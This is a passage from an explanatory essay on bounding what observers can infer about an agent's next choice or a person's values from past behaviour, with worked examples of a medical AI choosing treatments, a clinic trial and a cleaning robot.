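|---|---|---|---|
| Men only, or gender dropped | 10.6 points | 11 points | 4% |
| Outside model, very unsure about women | 7.8 points | 43 points | 100% |
| Outside model, accurate information | −0.2 points | 17 points | 98% |
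| Outside model, information with the wrong sign | 20.5 points | 16 points | 0% |

Using wrong outside information gave worse results than using none. The narrow intervals in the top row are also misleading. When the trial had 500 men instead of 1,000, the share of intervals containing the true value rose from 4 to 28 percent, only because the intervals were wider. More data about men narrowed the intervals around an answer that was wrong for the clinic, much as observing more choices does with a misspecified preference model.

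A clinic with no outside information could calculate bounds by assuming the most extreme results for women. At one extreme, every woman offered a kit gets tested and no woman invited to walk in does. At the other, the reverse is true. Combined with the men's raw percentages, these extremes put the effect for the whole clinic between −44 and +71 points. This range is too wide to help the clinic choose a message, but it doesn't depend on any guess about women.

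### What past behaviour implies about the next choice

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply bounds of this kind to AI agents. They ask what observers can conclude about an agent's choices in one environment from watching it in another. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model of its environment and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observers see the agent's circumstances, its decisions and the resulting utility, but not its model.

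An agent is grounded in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. Grounding doesn't settle what the agent expects elsewhere, because two models can agree about everything in the training environment and still disagree about a new one. The preference gap measures how much better one decision *d* looks to the agent than another, *d*\*, in the new environment:

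$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}[\,Y \mid \text{new environment}, d\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{M}}[\,Y \mid \text{new environment}, d^*\,]$$

Here *M̂* is the agent's model and *Y* is utility, scaled from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. If the gap is positive under every model that fits the observations, the agent will not choose *d*\*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

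Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Whether a treatment works depends on the patient's blood pressure and on a hidden state, such as general fitness, which also affects blood pressure. There are five equally likely hidden states:

| Hidden state | Blood pressure on target | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
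| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

Overall, A works for 60 percent of patients and B for 40 percent, so a grounded agent chooses A. A hospital wants to use the agent for patients who all take a second drug that puts their blood pressure on target. Among patients whose blood pressure was already on target, A always worked and B worked half the time, so it would seem even safer to predict that the agent will choose A.

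But those were the patients in states 1 and 4. Nobody has seen how either treatment works in states 2, 3 and 5 with blood pressure on target, and the agent's model could contain anything there. In the model least favourable to A, A fails in all three states and B works in all three. A then works for 40 percent of patients (states 1 and 4) and B for 80 percent (all but state 1), for a gap of −0.4. In general, the least possible gap in favour of *d* is

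$$P_d(\text{condition, success}) + P_{d^*}(\text{condition, failure}) - 1$$

where the condition is the one that will now apply to everyone. For A over B this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For B over A it is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, because A never failed in a patient whose blood pressure was on target. Both are negative, so observers can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues write out two complete models that fit the observations equally well. In one, A works for 80 percent of the new patients and B for 20 percent, and in the other A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent.

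The transport formula would have given A an advantage of 50 points. It doesn't apply here because the hidden state affects both blood pressure and the outcome, so blood pressure isn't S-admissible. People whose blood pressure is naturally on target may respond differently from people who reach the same level with a drug.

### When observers can rule a decision out

Suppose instead that 90 percent of patients already had their blood pressure on target. In 80 percent of all patients given A, blood pressure was on target and A worked. In 50 percent of all patients given B, it was on target and B failed. The smallest possible gap between the success rates of A and B is now 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. Even if A failed and B worked in every unseen case, A would still have the higher success rate, so a grounded agent will not choose B.

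The bounds tighten as the new condition becomes more common in the observed data because fewer cases are left to fill in. If a share *q* of the observed cases had the condition under either decision, the unseen share is 1 − *q*. Each decision's expected utility can then vary across a range 1 − *q* wide, so the range for the gap between them is 2(1 − *q*) wide. In the original example, *q* is 0.4 and the gap in favour of A runs from −0.4 to 0.8. In the changed example, *q* is 0.9 and the gap runs from 0.3 to 0.5.

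With the original success rates of 100 and 50 percent, observers could rule out B only if more than two thirds of patients had their blood pressure on target. Even if A always worked under the condition and B never did, observers could rule out B only if the condition held in more than half of the observed cases. So these bounds can't rule anything out in a situation that has been rare. If the situation has never occurred, *q* is zero and the gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

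Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range if the agent is grounded in all of them, because observers can then use the tightest bound for each decision. But they also need to know what the new environment changes. Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour cannot constrain the gap if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will be different. In another version, everyone knows that 90 percent of the new patients will have their blood pressure on target, up from 40 percent, but not why. The paper's lower bounds for patients on target are then −0.55 and −1, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when a drug sets everyone's blood pressure. These bounds may be looser than necessary.

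Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from anything it does. Under one common definition, a decision is fair if its utility for the person would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Behaviour can't show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense, because the possible values for the difference in utility always include zero and span a range of 1.

### Relaxing the assumptions

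All of this assumes a competent agent that chooses the best option and has an accurate model of its training environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes such a model plausible for very capable agents. If we know an agent's utility and the agent keeps choosing well after every local change to its environment, we can use its choices to recover an approximate causal model of whatever affects that utility. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that watching an agent's policy isn't generally enough to recover its model, and notes that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps. Grounding may therefore hold for only some parts of an environment.

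Bellot and colleagues relax the assumptions one at a time. If the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 for each decision, the lower bounds for the medical example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated these bounds by random sampling, which can miss the worst case, and direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9. The 0.3 from the changed example would fall to 0.1, so observers could still rule out B.

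An agent may also fail to notice small differences between decisions. Observers can then rule something out only if the least possible gap exceeds some threshold λ. If the agent might overlook a difference of 0.35, a gap of 0.3 isn't enough.

The relaxation most relevant to values concerns an agent that has learned to pursue a proxy, *Y*\*, instead of the utility that observers measure. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever the measured outcome is good, the proxy is also satisfied with probability at least 0.9. The bounds become 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. They call these bounds only slightly lower than before, but a bound of this form can never be positive, so observers can't use it to rule out any decision. Under this assumption, the proxy could also be satisfied when the outcome is bad, in which case the agent might not care which treatment it gives. If the proxy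 also fails with probability at least 0.9 whenever the outcome is bad, the bound in the changed example is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.17, and observers can rule out B again.

Assumptions about causes, by contrast, narrow the range. If observers knew that nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and the outcome, the transport formula would apply and the gap in the original example would be exactly 0.5. The paper shows that even a partial version of this assumption gives tighter bounds.

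### From predicting machines to inferring a person's values

Bellot and colleagues write about people predicting AI systems, and they don't extend their argument to a machine that infers a person's values. Their observers can measure the agent's utility but are unsure what the agent believes about the world. The cleaning robot's software has roughly the opposite problem, because it has to infer the customer's utility.

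The software would need some measure of how well each routine served the customer, including routines they would normally avoid. The customer would have to be grounded, meaning that they know what each routine does in familiar conditions. Someone who has never thought about what the camera records is not grounded. The customer would also have to choose roughly what is best for them, although people's mistakes are often systematic. Their values would have to stay the same in the new conditions, which rules out cases where they haven't yet worked out what they want.

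Suppose all of that holds, and the customer with the confidential files marks each cleaning as satisfactory or not. The files were on the desk one day in ten. On those days, the customer was always satisfied with the slow, camera-free routine and never with the fast one that films the study. From now on, the files will be out every day. The smallest possible gap in favour of the camera-free routine is 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, so the customer could still prefer the fast one despite this perfect record. For example, the files may have been out mainly before deadlines, when the customer couldn't stand the noise of the fast routine. If the company could arrange for the files to be out on randomly chosen days, they would no longer tend to be out before deadlines, and the ratings from those days would estimate the gap directly.

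Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) also change the conditions deliberately in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their software infers an expert's reward and chooses the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. An environment reveals only the parts of the reward that affect what the expert does there. Villin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from using the inferred reward in a new environment. One part of this limit shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it.

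In one experiment with small artificial environments, researchers inferred a reward from 100 demonstrations and tested it in 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment and 0.03 when they came from ten in rotation. In another experiment, with mazes, the researchers' software often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it valued every square it could reach equally.

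Their guarantees assume a near-optimal expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. New environments can therefore reveal a weight that earlier ones left undetermined, but they cannot reveal a feature that was left out of the sum.

### A range or a single best guess

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when several rewards fit the evidence, most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were correct. They propose computing the range of answers that the evidence allows. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road, and the software has to estimate how strongly she prefers always steering right to always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, such as comparisons between routes, the strength of her preference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, and the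 true value was 0.39.

Lazzati and Metelli report the midpoint, 0.2, together with the largest possible error, 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward could be off by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback are not enough to tell which way Alice prefers to steer, and anyone shown only the 0.2 would not know that.

This range covers only rewards that the software can represent, so it can be narrow and still miss the true reward. The region that Shenfeld and colleagues compute for a newcomer's weights has the same limitation. The bounds in the medical example avoid it by allowing any utility from 0 to 1 in the unseen cases, which also makes them so wide.

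Some methods give a compromise between a single estimate and the widest possible range. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a parameter for how much outcomes may differ between two populations. The lowest setting gives the ordinary transported estimate, and the range widens towards the worst case as the parameter grows. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses an ordinary estimate where the data give good coverage and bounds the rest by assuming a limit on how quickly outcomes can change from one case to the next.

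A simple version works for the medical agent. Suppose that, with blood pressure on target, each treatment's success rate among the 60 percent of unseen patients is within ε of its rate among the patients already observed. For ε up to 0.5, the least possible gap in favour of A is

$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times (0.5 - 2\varepsilon) = 0.5 - 1.2\,\varepsilon$$

which stays positive until ε reaches about 0.42. So the prediction that the agent will choose A fails only if the hidden state can shift success rates by more than 42 percentage points. Someone who knows the medicine could judge whether that is plausible, which they couldn't do with a bare estimate of 0.5 or a range from −0.4 to 0.8.

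Even the widest range can guide a decision. If a doctor had to choose a treatment for the new patients, A would be the more cautious choice, because it could be worse than B by at most 0.4, while B could be worse than A by up to 0.8. For the cleaning robot, the advantage of leaving the camera off ranges from −0.8 to 1. This favours leaving it off only slightly, so the robot should still ask the customer.
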